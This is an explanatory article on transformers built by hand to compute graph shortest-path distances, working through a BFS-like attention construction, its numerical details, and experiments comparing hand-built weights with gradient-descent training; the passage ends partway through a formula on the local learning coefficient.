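# Transformers built by hand to compute graph distances, and what gradient descent finds

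## Graph distances, transformers, and building versus learning a solution

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. What it computes depends on its weights, numbers that are normally learned by training on examples. For a few well-understood tasks, though, a person can work out suitable weights by hand. One such task is finding the distance between two points in a graph. *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths* (Wang, Westover and Zhao, 2024) gives handwritten weights for this task and also trains a transformer on it. Theorists have since produced many more hand-built solutions, often accompanied by experiments. Training may find the hand-built solution, a different one that works as well, or a rule of thumb that fails on unusual graphs.

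### One small graph

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each of which joins two vertices. For example, a graph with vertices 1 to 5 might have the four edges 1–3, 1–4, 3–4 and 2–4. Vertices 1, 3 and 4 then form a triangle, vertex 2 is joined only to vertex 4, and vertex 5 has no edges. The edges in this example have no direction; in a directed graph, each edge leads one way only.

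A path is a sequence of vertices in which an edge joins each to the next, and its length is its number of edges. The distance between two vertices is the length of a shortest path between them. The distance from 1 to 2 is 2, because the shortest path is 1–4–2; another path, 1–3–4–2, has length 3. No path leads from 1 to 5, and *Lecture 9* of Demaine, Ku and Solomon's algorithms course at MIT follows the usual convention of setting the distance for such pairs to infinity. Reachability, usually called connectivity in undirected graphs, is only whether a path exists. It can be determined from the distance, which is finite exactly when there is a path.

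The diameter is the largest finite distance in the graph, which is 2 in the drawing. Under many textbook definitions, it would be infinite because vertex 5 is cut off. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the finite version, which measures how many edges a computation may have to follow to reach an answer.

The adjacency matrix A holds the same graph as a table, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the row's vertex to the column's:

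| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Powers of this matrix count walks, which are paths that may revisit vertices. The entry of Aᵏ in row i and column j is the number of k-step walks from i to j. The entry in row 1, column 2 is 0 in A and 1 in A², because the only two-step walk from 1 to 2 is 1–4–2. For two different vertices, the distance is the smallest k for which their entry in Aᵏ is non-zero. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, which adds a loop from every vertex to itself. A walk can then stay at a vertex for a step, so the entry in the k-th power is positive exactly when the distance is at most k. Deciding connectivity this way is called matrix powering.

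The standard algorithm for distances is breadth-first search, or BFS, which works outward from a starting vertex in levels. Starting at vertex 1, level 0 contains only vertex 1, and its neighbours 3 and 4 make up level 1. The search then checks the neighbours of 3, which are 1 and 4 and already have distances, and the neighbours of 4, where only vertex 2 is new. So 2 gets distance 2. Its only neighbour is 4, so level 3 is empty and the search stops. The search did not reach vertex 5, so 5 gets distance infinity. BFS cannot skip a reachable vertex, because any vertex at distance i has a neighbour at distance i − 1. It also takes little computation, since each vertex enters at most one level and the search examines each edge at most twice.

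### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model but will be vertices or edges here. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

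Only attention moves information from one token to another. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. In the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, the weight that token i puts on token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the keys. This last operation, exponentiate and divide by the total, is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum of all the values, and a further matrix fits the result to the residual stream.

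In the five-vertex graph, each vertex can be a token with ten numbers. The first five mark which vertex it is, and the last five are its row of the adjacency matrix, so vertex 1 becomes (1,0,0,0,0 | 0,0,1,1,0). With suitable weights, the key is the first half of the token, the value is the second half, and the query is the second half multiplied by 11.18. The query of vertex 1 then has a dot product of 11.18 with the keys of vertices 3 and 4, and 0 with the rest. Dividing by √5 gives scores of 5 and 0. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, vertices 3 and 4 get a weight of 0.495 each and the other three get 0.003 each. The weighted sum of the values is roughly (0.99, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0). The second entry was 0 in vertex 1's own row and is now 0.50 because a path runs from vertex 1 to vertex 2 through vertex 4.

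The feed-forward part is a small network that works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by another matrix. Suppose the attention output goes into the second half of the vector, which becomes (0.99, 0.50, 1.50, 1.50, 0). A feed-forward part can set every entry above 0.3 to 1 and every entry below 0.2 to 0. The result is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), which marks the vertices within two steps of vertex 1.

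It fails for vertex 5. Its row is all zeros, so all its scores are equal, the softmax gives every vertex a weight of 0.2, and vertex 5 receives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0) as if it were connected to every vertex. Adding a loop from each vertex to itself fixes this. A vertex with forty neighbours causes another problem, because each neighbour gets only about a fortieth of the weight and a cut-off at 0.3 removes it. Much of the work in building transformers by hand goes into details like these.

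A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and all the heads add their outputs to the same stream. The original transformer had eight heads and a stream of 512 numbers per token, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Language models normally let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Transformers for graphs often drop that restriction, as the example did.

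### Ways of presenting the graph

The worked case used one token per vertex. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) uses this format, with each vertex's row of the adjacency matrix as its token. A graph with n vertices takes only n tokens, but each token is n numbers long, so the vectors have to grow with the graph.

The alternative is a list of edges. For the drawing it would be 1–3, 1–4, 3–4, 2–4, followed by the question. Wang and colleagues trained their model on one token per edge, made by joining the embeddings of the two endpoints, and left out positional information because the order of the edges doesn't matter. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, use three tokens per edge, for its source, its target and a separator. Edge lists keep the vectors short for sparse graphs. But Yehudai and colleagues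 point out that dense graphs can have on the order of n² edges, and since attention compares every token with every other, the computation grows like n⁴.

The choice of tokens also affects how many layers a transformer needs and which graphs it can tell apart. *Lost in Tokenization* (Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares adjacency rows with tokens that list, for each vertex, the probability that a random walk is back at its start after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. With the random-walk tokens, a transformer can determine whether a graph has a closed walk of k steps in a fixed number of layers. With adjacency rows, the number of layers must grow with log k, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. However, the random-walk tokens lose information. A graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges can have the same tokens as one that cannot, and no number of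 layers can then distinguish them. A claim about what a transformer can do with a given number of layers should therefore specify the input format. Wang and colleagues use vertex tokens in their hand-built model and edge tokens in their trained one, so training could not have reproduced the hand-built weights exactly.

In a third line of work, the input contains no graph, and the model has to store one fixed graph in its weights during training. The model in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) receives a single vertex and has to output one that follows it. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), the vocabulary is the vertex names plus "Y" and "N". Storing the graph in the weights can greatly change how hard a task is. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan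 and colleagues (2025) study graphs made of equal arms that radiate from a centre, where the task is to name the path from the centre to a given tip. Earlier transformers that received a new graph of this shape in each input failed even on small graphs. Models that memorised one graph succeeded on very large ones, including for tips whose full paths were absent from training. But such tests use new questions about the memorised graph, so they don't show whether the model can handle a new graph.

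### Existing weights and learned weights

Expressivity is about what an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights, while learnability is about what training finds from a given start and on given data. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) begins with a familiar problem in which a network's accuracy goes up and down during training but never gets good. The model may be too large and have overfitted its training examples, good weights may exist that the training procedure cannot reach, or there may be no good weights to find. Only the last explanation concerns expressivity.

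The usual training procedure is gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the true distance is 2 and the model outputs 2.5, the squared error is 0.25, and the loss averages such errors over many examples. Starting from random weights w, the procedure computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

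w ← w − η∇L(w),

with η the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the rule favours breadth-first search as such, and a change that lowers the loss by exploiting an accident of the training graphs counts just as much.

An explicit construction is a specific choice of weights, with an argument that the network then performs the task. A valid construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Impossibility proofs carry over to training much better, because if no weights work, no training run can find any. For example, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s), and they construct a four-layer transformer that can. They also remark that an earlier two-layer construction depended on attention that picks out only the highest-scoring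 tokens and on an unusual form of normalisation, neither of which works with standard gradient methods.

More realistic assumptions seem to make theory a somewhat better guide to what transformers learn. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure on Sudokus. Theory based on softmax attention with rounded numbers matched what they learned better than theory based on idealised attention and high precision. This evidence comes from one setting, and even the realistic theory overestimates what transformers learn on some other tasks. Ma and Sojoudi prove separate theorems about building a solution and learning one. One gives weights with which a two-layer transformer searches a graph, and another shows that training on suitably curated data leads a two-layer transformer to such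 behaviour.

A construction also leaves open how many other weights fit the same data. Infinitely many weights compute even a single function because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the residual stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A neat hand-written solution therefore has infinitely many equivalents that look like noise. Larger networks allow even more variation. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) fits a narrow transformer inside a wide one by zeroing the connections through which the spare dimensions would interfere, and many of the remaining weights can take any value. The paper's small networks come from a relative of RASP, a programming language for describing transformers.

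None of this matters to someone who only cares about the outputs. Solutions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere are the bigger problem. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied models that memorise graphs. A lookup table of edges would fit the training edges perfectly, and so would a spatial arrangement of the vertices that reflects the graph's overall shape, but only the spatial arrangement makes long paths easy to find. Training tends to produce the spatial arrangement, and the usual explanations, such as a lack of room for the table, don't account for this.

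### Why distances make a good test

Wang and colleagues chose shortest paths partly because random graphs and their correct answers are easy to generate, and because there is a simple exact algorithm that a transformer can imitate. Each question also has exactly one right answer, so grading the model requires no judgement.

There are too many possible graphs for the model to have memorized the answers. Wang and colleagues estimate that their procedure can produce about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ different graphs on 15 vertices. At 4 bits per answer, a complete table would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ bits. Their trained model has 550,433 parameters of 32 bits each, or about 18 million bits. (They mistakenly give a tenth of that figure, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Even a table of only the 314 million training examples, if all were distinct, would be about 70 times too big for the model.

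The count rules out a lookup table, but a model could still use a shortcut. In a random graph, two vertices with many neighbours usually belong to the same connected component, so a model can do well on connectivity by checking whether both have many neighbours. Testing on new graphs from the same random source will not reliably expose this shortcut, called degree counting. An out-of-distribution test can, because it uses graphs from a different source, such as larger graphs or graphs of another shape.

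Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. They counted a graph as correct only if the model got every pair of vertices right. The score was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten, where every vertex in a clique is joined to every other. A model that relied on counting each vertex's neighbours would wrongly connect the two cliques, because every vertex in them has nine neighbours. It would also tend to miss real connections at the ends of the chains, where vertices have only one neighbour. Neither a broad search over training settings nor adding more layers helped. Yet Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can, with some setting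 of its weights, get every pair right in these chains and cliques, so they look for the cause in the training data.

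## A breadth-first search written by hand into attention weights

Wang and colleagues' handwritten weights use one layer for each step of a breadth-first search (BFS). Westover, Wang and Zhao explain this design in their proposal for the same project, *Investigating Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers*. They thought a model that learned a simple circuit would be more likely to generalise, and BFS fits into a transformer as a very simple circuit if there are at least as many layers as the graph's diameter, as the handwritten weights confirm.

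The construction takes an undirected graph with vertices 1 to n and outputs the distance from vertex 1 to vertex 2. Wang and colleagues report a mean squared error below 10⁻⁶, and larger constants in the weights would reduce it further. Their text explains the idea in a few paragraphs, but most of the details are in the appendix code, in a class called SillyTransformer.

### The tokens

There are n + 1 tokens, one for each vertex and one extra, the answer token, which collects the result. Each token is a vector of 4n + 2 numbers, divided into blocks:

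| Block | Size | In the token of vertex v | In the answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbours | n | v's row of the adjacency matrix | zeros |
| Reach | n | starts as a copy of Neighbours | has no meaning for the graph |
| Out | n | not used | starts at zero; layer i fills in entry i |
| Self | n | a 1 in position v, zeros elsewhere | zeros |
| Not-answer flag | 1 | 1 | 0 |

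The Self block is one-hot, meaning that it contains a single 1. Neighbours, Self and the flags never change. The search happens in Reach, where a 1 in position w of v's token means that v can get to w. At the start, Reach has 1s only for the vertices one edge from v. Each layer extends the search by one edge, so after layer i, Reach marks every vertex within i + 1 edges of v.

### One head for each intermediate vertex

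Every layer has n + 1 attention heads. Heads 1 to n extend each vertex's reach by one edge, and head j handles the routes whose second-to-last vertex is j. In head j, vertex v attends to vertex w exactly when v reaches j and w is a neighbour of j. The value vector of w is its Self block, so v receives a 1 in position w, which the residual stream adds to v's Reach block.

The queries and keys need only two numbers each. For vertices v and w, they are

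query of v = (S · Reach_v[j], 1),  key of w = (Neighbours_w[j], 0),

and the key of the answer token is (0, R). S and R are large constants, with S well above R; the code names them SUPABIG and BIG. The score is the dot product, without the usual division by √d. So v gives a score of S to the neighbours of j if it reaches j, a score of R to the answer token in every case, and 0 to everything else.

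With a separate head for each j, all the vertices that v should attend to in a head have the same score. A single head that compared the whole Reach block of v with the whole Neighbours block of w would not ensure this, because the dot product would count the intermediate vertices. If two routes led to one vertex and only one to another, their scores would be 2S and S, and with a large S the softmax would give almost all the weight to the first vertex and lose the second.

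Induction shows that the heads find every vertex they should and no others. Suppose that before layer i the Reach block of v marks exactly the vertices at the end of some walk of 1 to i edges from v. Any walk of i + 1 edges from v to w has a last stop j before w. Since v already reaches j, head j adds w. Head j adds only neighbours of j, and only when v already reaches j, so every vertex it adds is at the end of a walk of at most i + 1 edges from v. A vertex with at least one neighbour also reaches itself after the first layer, by going out along an edge and back, but this does no harm.

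Wang and colleagues call the result BFS-like. Textbook BFS expands each vertex once, when it first finds it, while in each layer these heads expand every vertex found so far. They also search from all n vertices at the same time. The search from vertex 1 doesn't depend on the others, because it uses only its own Reach block and the fixed Neighbours and Self blocks. The other searches aren't needed for the distance from 1 to 2, but with more readouts they would give the distances between all pairs.

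### A place for attention to rest

In the first section's example, vertex 5 had no edges but seemed to be connected to every vertex, because softmax weights must sum to 1. The answer token prevents this. When v does not reach j, every vertex has a score of 0 in head j and the answer token has a score of R, so it gets almost all the attention. Its Self block is empty, so v receives almost nothing.

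When v reaches j, the neighbours of j score S and outweigh the answer token. Suppose S is 100 and R is 50. In a head where v does not reach j, each vertex gets a weight of about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²². In a head where v reaches j and j has two neighbours, each neighbour gets ½ and the answer token gets about 10⁻²².

Trained transformers do something very similar when they form an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of the attention whatever the input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. Small models trained on the task did so. The sink is unnecessary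 if the attention weights do not have to sum to 1, and a variant that uses ReLU in place of softmax learned the task without one.

The empty Self block has a learned counterpart too. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove that if a head puts all its attention on one token and must output zero, that token's value must be zero. They then trained a single head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the rest. Across the runs they tested, training settled on a sink whose value shrank towards zero, as in the hand-written weights, although the head could in principle have made several non-zero values cancel. These tasks are far simpler than a graph search, so the results don't show whether training would find the rest of the construction.

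### Turning fractions back into ones

If j has several neighbours, head j divides the weight among them, so a vertex that v has just reached through j gets 1/2, 1/3 or 1/14 in v's Reach block, depending on how many neighbours j has. Other entries become too large because several heads add to them or because they already held a 1. If these values were not corrected, they would distort the scores in the next layer. For example, an entry of 1/14 would give a score of S/14 instead of S.

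At the end of each layer, the code therefore applies the function

x → 2 · sigmoid(cx) − 1, where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

to every entry of Reach. It sends 0 to 0 and large positive numbers to almost exactly 1. The constant c, which the code names CURSE, determines how quickly it rises. With c = 40, an entry of ½ ends up about 4 × 10⁻⁹ short of 1. The smallest genuine entry in a 15-vertex graph is 1/14, which occurs when j is a neighbour of all the other vertices. To bring it equally close to 1, c must be 280.

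The function pushes small genuine values up to 1, but it also amplifies small errors instead of pushing them down to 0, a weakness the text does not discuss. Near zero it multiplies its input by c/2, which is 140 if c is 280. Suppose vertex 1 has no edges in a graph of 15 vertices, and R is 20. In each of the 15 reach heads, a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ leaks to every vertex, so each Reach entry of vertex 1 receives about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The function turns this into about 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the first layer, 6 × 10⁻⁴ in the second and 0.09 in the third. After the fourth layer, the isolated vertex appears to reach the whole graph.

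A larger R prevents this. With c at 280, R has to be nearly 80 for the leak to stay negligible through all 15 layers. Above about 104, the leak is exactly zero, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻¹⁰⁴ to zero.

A standard feed-forward part could do the rounding better. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, face the same difficulty, since softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1 when there is a choice of tokens. They round with

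f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 · ReLU(x − ¾),

which is exactly 0 up to ¼ and exactly 1 from ¾ upwards. For the Reach block, the thresholds would have to be lower, because a genuine value can be as small as 1/(n − 1). Cut-offs at 1/(3n) and 2/(3n) would work, with the factor 2 replaced by 3n. The feed-forward part would also need one more ReLU for each entry, to subtract the old value from the residual stream.

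This function is flat near zero, so it would erase small leaks in every layer. The leak would only have to stay below 1/(3n), and an R of about 7 is enough for 15 vertices.

### Recording the moment of arrival

The extra head in each layer checks whether vertex 1 has reached vertex 2 yet. Only the answer token uses it. The head gives each vertex w a score of

T · (a + b − 1),

where T is S + R, a is 1 if w is vertex 1 and 0 otherwise, and b is the entry for vertex 2 in w's Reach block. Vertex 1 scores 0 as long as it does not reach vertex 2, and T from then on. Every other vertex scores 0 or −T. The answer token gives itself a moderate score M (MED in the code), which is above 0 but far below T.

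So the answer token attends to itself until vertex 1 reaches vertex 2, and then switches to vertex 1. The value in this head is 1 for vertex 1 and 0 for all other tokens. In layer i the head writes it to entry i of the answer token's Out block. After the last layer, the code computes

distance = 1 + Σᵢ (1 − Outᵢ),

which is 1 plus the number of layers at which vertex 1 had not yet reached vertex 2. The extra head reads the Reach block as it stands at the start of the layer, when it covers i edges. If the distance is d, the first d − 1 entries of Out are therefore 0 and the rest are 1.

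M largely determines the final error. While the answer token attends to itself, vertex 1 still gets an attention weight of about e⁻ᴹ, and nothing rounds the Out block, so the resulting errors add up. In a 15-vertex graph with no path from vertex 1 to vertex 2, there are fifteen of them. Keeping their sum below 0.001, which means a squared error below 10⁻⁶, requires M to be at least about 9.6.

### The path 1–3–4–2, layer by layer

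Take a graph with four vertices in a chain, 1–3–4–2. The distance from 1 to 2 is 3. There are five tokens of 18 numbers each, and four layers of five heads. The Neighbours blocks, with the entries in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, are 0010 for vertex 1, 0001 for vertex 2, 1001 for vertex 3 and 0110 for vertex 4. Only the token of vertex 1 affects the answer:

| Layer | Reach of vertex 1 at the start | Heads that find something | Vertex 1 receives | Entry of Out |
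|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | ½, 0, 0, ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 4 | ½, ½, 1½, ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | ½, ½, 1½, 1½ | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | ½, ½, 1½, 1½ | 1 |

At the start of layer 1, vertex 1 reaches only vertex 3. In head 3, it attends to vertex 3's two neighbours (vertex 4 and vertex 1 itself) with weight ½ each. In the other three reach heads, it attends to the answer token. Its Reach block becomes (½, 0, 1, ½), which the squashing function turns into (1, 0, 1, 1). The extra head reads the block as it was at the start of the layer, where the second position is 0, so it writes 0.

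At the start of layer 2, vertex 1 reaches vertices 1, 3 and 4. Head 1 contributes vertex 3, the only neighbour of vertex 1. Head 3 again contributes halves for vertices 1 and 4. Head 4 contributes halves for vertices 2 and 3, which adds vertex 2 for the first time. Adding these contributions to the old block gives (1½, ½, 2½, 1½), and the squashing function turns this into four 1s. But the extra head reads the block from the start of the layer, when the entry for vertex 2 was still 0, so the second entry of Out is also 0.

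In layer 3 the extra head finds the 1, the answer token attends to vertex 1, and the third entry of Out becomes 1. Layer 4 does the same for the fourth entry, so Out is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the readout gives 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3.

This trace follows the design described in the text. The printed code seems to differ in one detail, a −T term in the extra head's key for the answer token. This term has to cancel a +T from the answer token's own Reach entry for vertex 2, and it does so from layer 2 on. In layer 1, the answer token's queries score all tokens equally, so it collects a little of every Self block. The squashing function then turns its Reach block into 1s, which supplies the +T from layer 2 on.

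At the start of layer 1, however, the answer token's Reach block appears to hold zeros. The token then can't attend to itself, and on this path it splits its attention between vertices 1 and 4, which both score 0. The first entry of Out becomes ½ and the output becomes 2.5. Wang and colleagues report a mean squared error below 10⁻⁶, which is hard to reconcile with an error this large, so the version they tested presumably handled the first layer differently. Starting the Reach block at 1 fixes the error.

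### When there is no path

Now suppose the four vertices have only the edges 1–3 and 2–4. Vertex 1's Reach block starts with only vertex 3, and head 3 adds vertex 3's only neighbour, vertex 1. From layer 2 on, heads 1 and 3 find only vertices already in the block, while in heads 2 and 4 vertex 1 attends to the answer token. The block therefore stays at (1, 0, 1, 0), all four entries of Out are 0, and the readout gives 1 + 4 = 5.

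For a graph with n vertices, the code outputs n + 1 if there is no path. The proposal by Westover and colleagues uses the same convention, but the description of their training data uses n. Either number can represent infinity, because a shortest path has at most n − 1 edges. The construction therefore has one layer more than it needs. With n − 1 layers, it would still compute every finite distance correctly, and it would output n for "no path", as in the description of the training data.

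Wang and colleagues' code generates random graphs and computes the correct distances with an ordinary BFS. Long shortest paths are uncommon in random graphs that haven't been selected for them, so a low average error is mainly evidence that the construction works for short distances. For long paths, the induction is a better reason to trust it, provided the constants are large enough for the rounding to hold.

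### What the construction costs

For a graph with 15 vertices, the construction uses 16 tokens of 62 numbers each and 15 layers with 16 heads each. It computes 61,440 attention scores to find one distance, whereas an ordinary BFS would make at most 210 edge checks, even if every pair of vertices were joined. Only 435 of the 37,200 entries in the code's weight matrices are nonzero at this size.

The number of heads is the least necessary of these requirements. The worked layer in the first section used a single head, in which each vertex copied the adjacency rows of the vertices it already reached. These vertices all have the same score, so the softmax drops none of them. With the answer token as the default target for attention and the same squashing function, one such head could replace all n reach heads. The Out block could also be a single number, since the readout uses only the sum of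 its entries.

A width that grows with n is harder to avoid. A token that records which vertices a search has found must be able to represent any subset of the n vertices, and there are 2ⁿ subsets. Ma and Sojoudi make this argument about depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before turning back. Their construction uses vectors whose length is proportional to n, and they note that an exact search could shorten them by at most a logarithmic factor.

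The number of layers is easier to reduce. In *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026), a hand-built transformer with two layers and two heads performs a depth-first search on a directed graph of any size. Its tokens are wider, with 6n + 3 numbers each, and it has to write out intermediate steps, whose number is proportional to the vertices plus the edges. Other constructions need only a single pass and far fewer than n layers, because each layer doubles or triples the distance covered.

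### How it differs from a transformer that someone would train

The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same task had almost the same width, 64, but only two heads in each of its 11 layers, and its input was a list of edges. The handwritten weights use a much more convenient input, in which each vertex token already contains its full row of the adjacency matrix. Copying that row is the first step of the search. A model that is given a list of edges must first gather each vertex's edges in one place, or use a method that doesn't require this. Wang and colleagues describe the convenient input as a simplifying assumption and consider it obvious how to remove it, but they do not write out the additional weights.

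The weights are also built for a fixed number of vertices. They work on a smaller graph if the missing vertices count as isolated, but adding a vertex requires another head in every layer, another layer and four more numbers in every token.

The handwritten heads also differ from trained ones in their attention scores. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention score in the heads of two language models, on an input of about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, and the largest in any head was 32.7. The handwritten heads need gaps of 80 or more at 15 vertices if they use the squashing function with c at 280. Much of this difference comes from the choice of function, though. With the flat rounding of Yang and colleagues, a gap of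 about 7 would be enough, which is within the range of the trained models.

No fixed gap between scores is enough for graphs of every size. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on each token must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. A resting place with a fixed score R would therefore receive too little weight in a large enough graph. This is a minor inconvenience for handwritten weights, because the required R grows only with the logarithm of n under flat rounding, but a trained model has to keep the scores it learned on smaller graphs.

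The squashing function, whose only weight is the constant c, replaces the feed-forward part of the usual architecture. The layers also lack normalisation, the rescaling of each token's vector that most transformers perform, which would disturb blocks of exact 0s and 1s. The code stores only one set of reach heads and reuses it in every layer. Only the extra head changes from layer to layer, and only in the position of Out to which it writes. This makes the construction close to a looped transformer, which applies the same layer several times. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so training would have to produce the same step separately in each one.

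## Perturbing the hand-built weights and training on the same task

Wang and colleagues ran two experiments with gradient descent. In one, they damaged the handwritten weights and tried to repair them by training. In the other, they trained a new transformer from random weights and then tested it on a kind of question that was not in its training data.

### Replacing one matrix with noise

For the first experiment, a function in the appendix code picks one weight matrix at random and overwrites it with random numbers of typical size 1. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, then trains the model from the damaged weights. Wang and colleagues report that the damage led to a high loss and that training brought it back down. They conclude that the solution is "somewhat findable" by gradient descent.

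For 15 vertices, the code stores a query, a key and a value matrix for each of the 15 shared reach heads and 15 extra heads, or 90 matrices in all. The largest have 930 entries each, out of 37,200 in total, so damaging one matrix leaves at least 97.5% of the weights unchanged. The intact matrices still perform most of the search and give the gradient a clear target for the damaged one. Training from random weights would have to make all the matrices useful together.

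The recovery is therefore evidence of a basin, a region of weights from which gradient descent reaches a low loss. The damage can replace a constant of 100 with noise of size 1, so the basin seems to extend some way in these directions. But the test doesn't show that training from random weights would enter it.

*A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) expresses the difference in mathematical terms. In some basins the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

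‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ · (L(w) − L*),

where L* is the lowest loss in the basin and μ is a positive constant. The slope can then vanish only at the bottom. Each step of size η multiplies the expected excess loss by at most 1 − ημ, apart from a small amount of noise, so convergence is fast. Without such a basin, no rule that chooses the starting weights from the input distribution alone can guarantee fast convergence. Even a simplified transformer can have a loss with two separate valleys along a single curve through its weights. The handwritten weights probably don't satisfy the inequality everywhere nearby, because their attention is so close to all-or-nothing that many gradients almost vanish.

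Training can reach a low loss without restoring the original weights. The printed code sets the learning rate to 10⁻⁶, and Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so restoring a constant of 100 would take on the order of 100 million steps. If the experiment used this learning rate, training more likely compensated for the damage than undid it.

The readout makes such compensation easy. Suppose the extra head in layer 10 stops writing. The output is then too high by 1 whenever the distance is 10 or less. If layer 9 writes a 2 where it used to write a 1, the output is correct again for every distance except 10. Distances of 10 are rare in random graphs, so the loss would be low despite these errors.

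Gradient descent can start at a correct solution and move away from it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, to predict the next symbol in artificial languages. They started gradient descent at weights that gave exactly the right probabilities in three languages, one of them balanced parentheses. Training moved the weights away from these values and made predictions on test strings worse, with or without the usual penalties on large weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found in a simpler case that the correct weights were not an optimum of the usual training objectives.

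The cause in those experiments doesn't apply to graph distances. The next symbol in a string is partly random, so its frequencies in a finite training set differ slightly from the true probabilities, and some incorrect weights fit the training set better than the correct ones. A graph fully determines its distances, so exact answers have zero error on any set of graphs. Wang and colleagues' code also generates its graphs at random instead of reusing a small fixed set.

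*Training a transformer to compose one step per layer* reports an experiment closer to the handwritten search, in which transformers trained first on final answers only and then on whole sequences. Models that learned to do one step per layer in the first phase consistently kept doing so in the second, but models did not reliably learn to do this.

### The local learning coefficient

Wang and colleagues justify their test by comparing it to the local learning coefficient. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weights give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

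V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

For the two-weight loss L = w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so the exponent λ is 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes and low in a cross-shaped region around them, and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000 but the cross's area by only a factor of 10. A lower λ means that more of the nearby weights are almost as good as the minimum. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has a λ of d/2, but λ can be much lower in neural networks because many changes to the weights barely affect the output.

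For a real network, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near w*. They take noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards w*, and compute

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

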